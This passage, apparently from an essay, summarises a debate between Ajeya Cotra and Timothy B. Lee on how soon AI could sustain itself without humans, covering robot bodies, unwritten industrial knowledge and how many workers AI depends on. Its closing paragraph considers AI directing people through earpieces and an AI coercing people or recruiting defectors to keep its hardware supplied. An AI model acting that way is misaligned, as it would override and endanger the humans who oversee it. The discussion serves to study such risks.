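A single shop can hire people for the jobs its robots can't do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss what it would take for AI to need nobody at all. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run its own power plants, repair its own machines, mine quartz and turn it into chips. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

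Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the main weakness is the software, which is improving quickly, and that manufacturers could produce enough bodies once the software made them useful. Lee thinks the bodies also have a long way to go. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. He also once wrote about delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company that made them was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

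Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person carrying the parts to the machine or repairing it when it breaks. That would often be cheaper than building a robot that could do everything. AGIBOT's robots fit this expectation, since they move on wheels and the company didn't have to make them walk. But one short trial can't show how fast robots are improving, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

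Knowledge that nobody has written down is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. Mona's café had the same problem with a single kitchen. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because demand for chips exceeds supply. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and work out the rest by trial and error, though only if its mistakes were tolerable.

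Cotra also thinks very capable AI systems might not need ordinary robots. They might direct people and machines in laboratory research that leads to tiny, self-copying devices, partly biological in design. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

For an agent that relies on people, the more useful question is how many it needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of that work with help from only thousands of humans. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. These jobs include climbing telephone poles and being on site when machinery fails at, say, a mine in Chile that supplies a metal for the chips.

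Lee accepts that AI could run a society through people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever it told them. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra worries about the stage when only hundreds or thousands of people are still needed, because an AI might then be able to coerce enough people or find enough willing defectors. While tens of millions are needed, an agent that wants to keep its hardware supplied depends on their cooperation, however well it can program.
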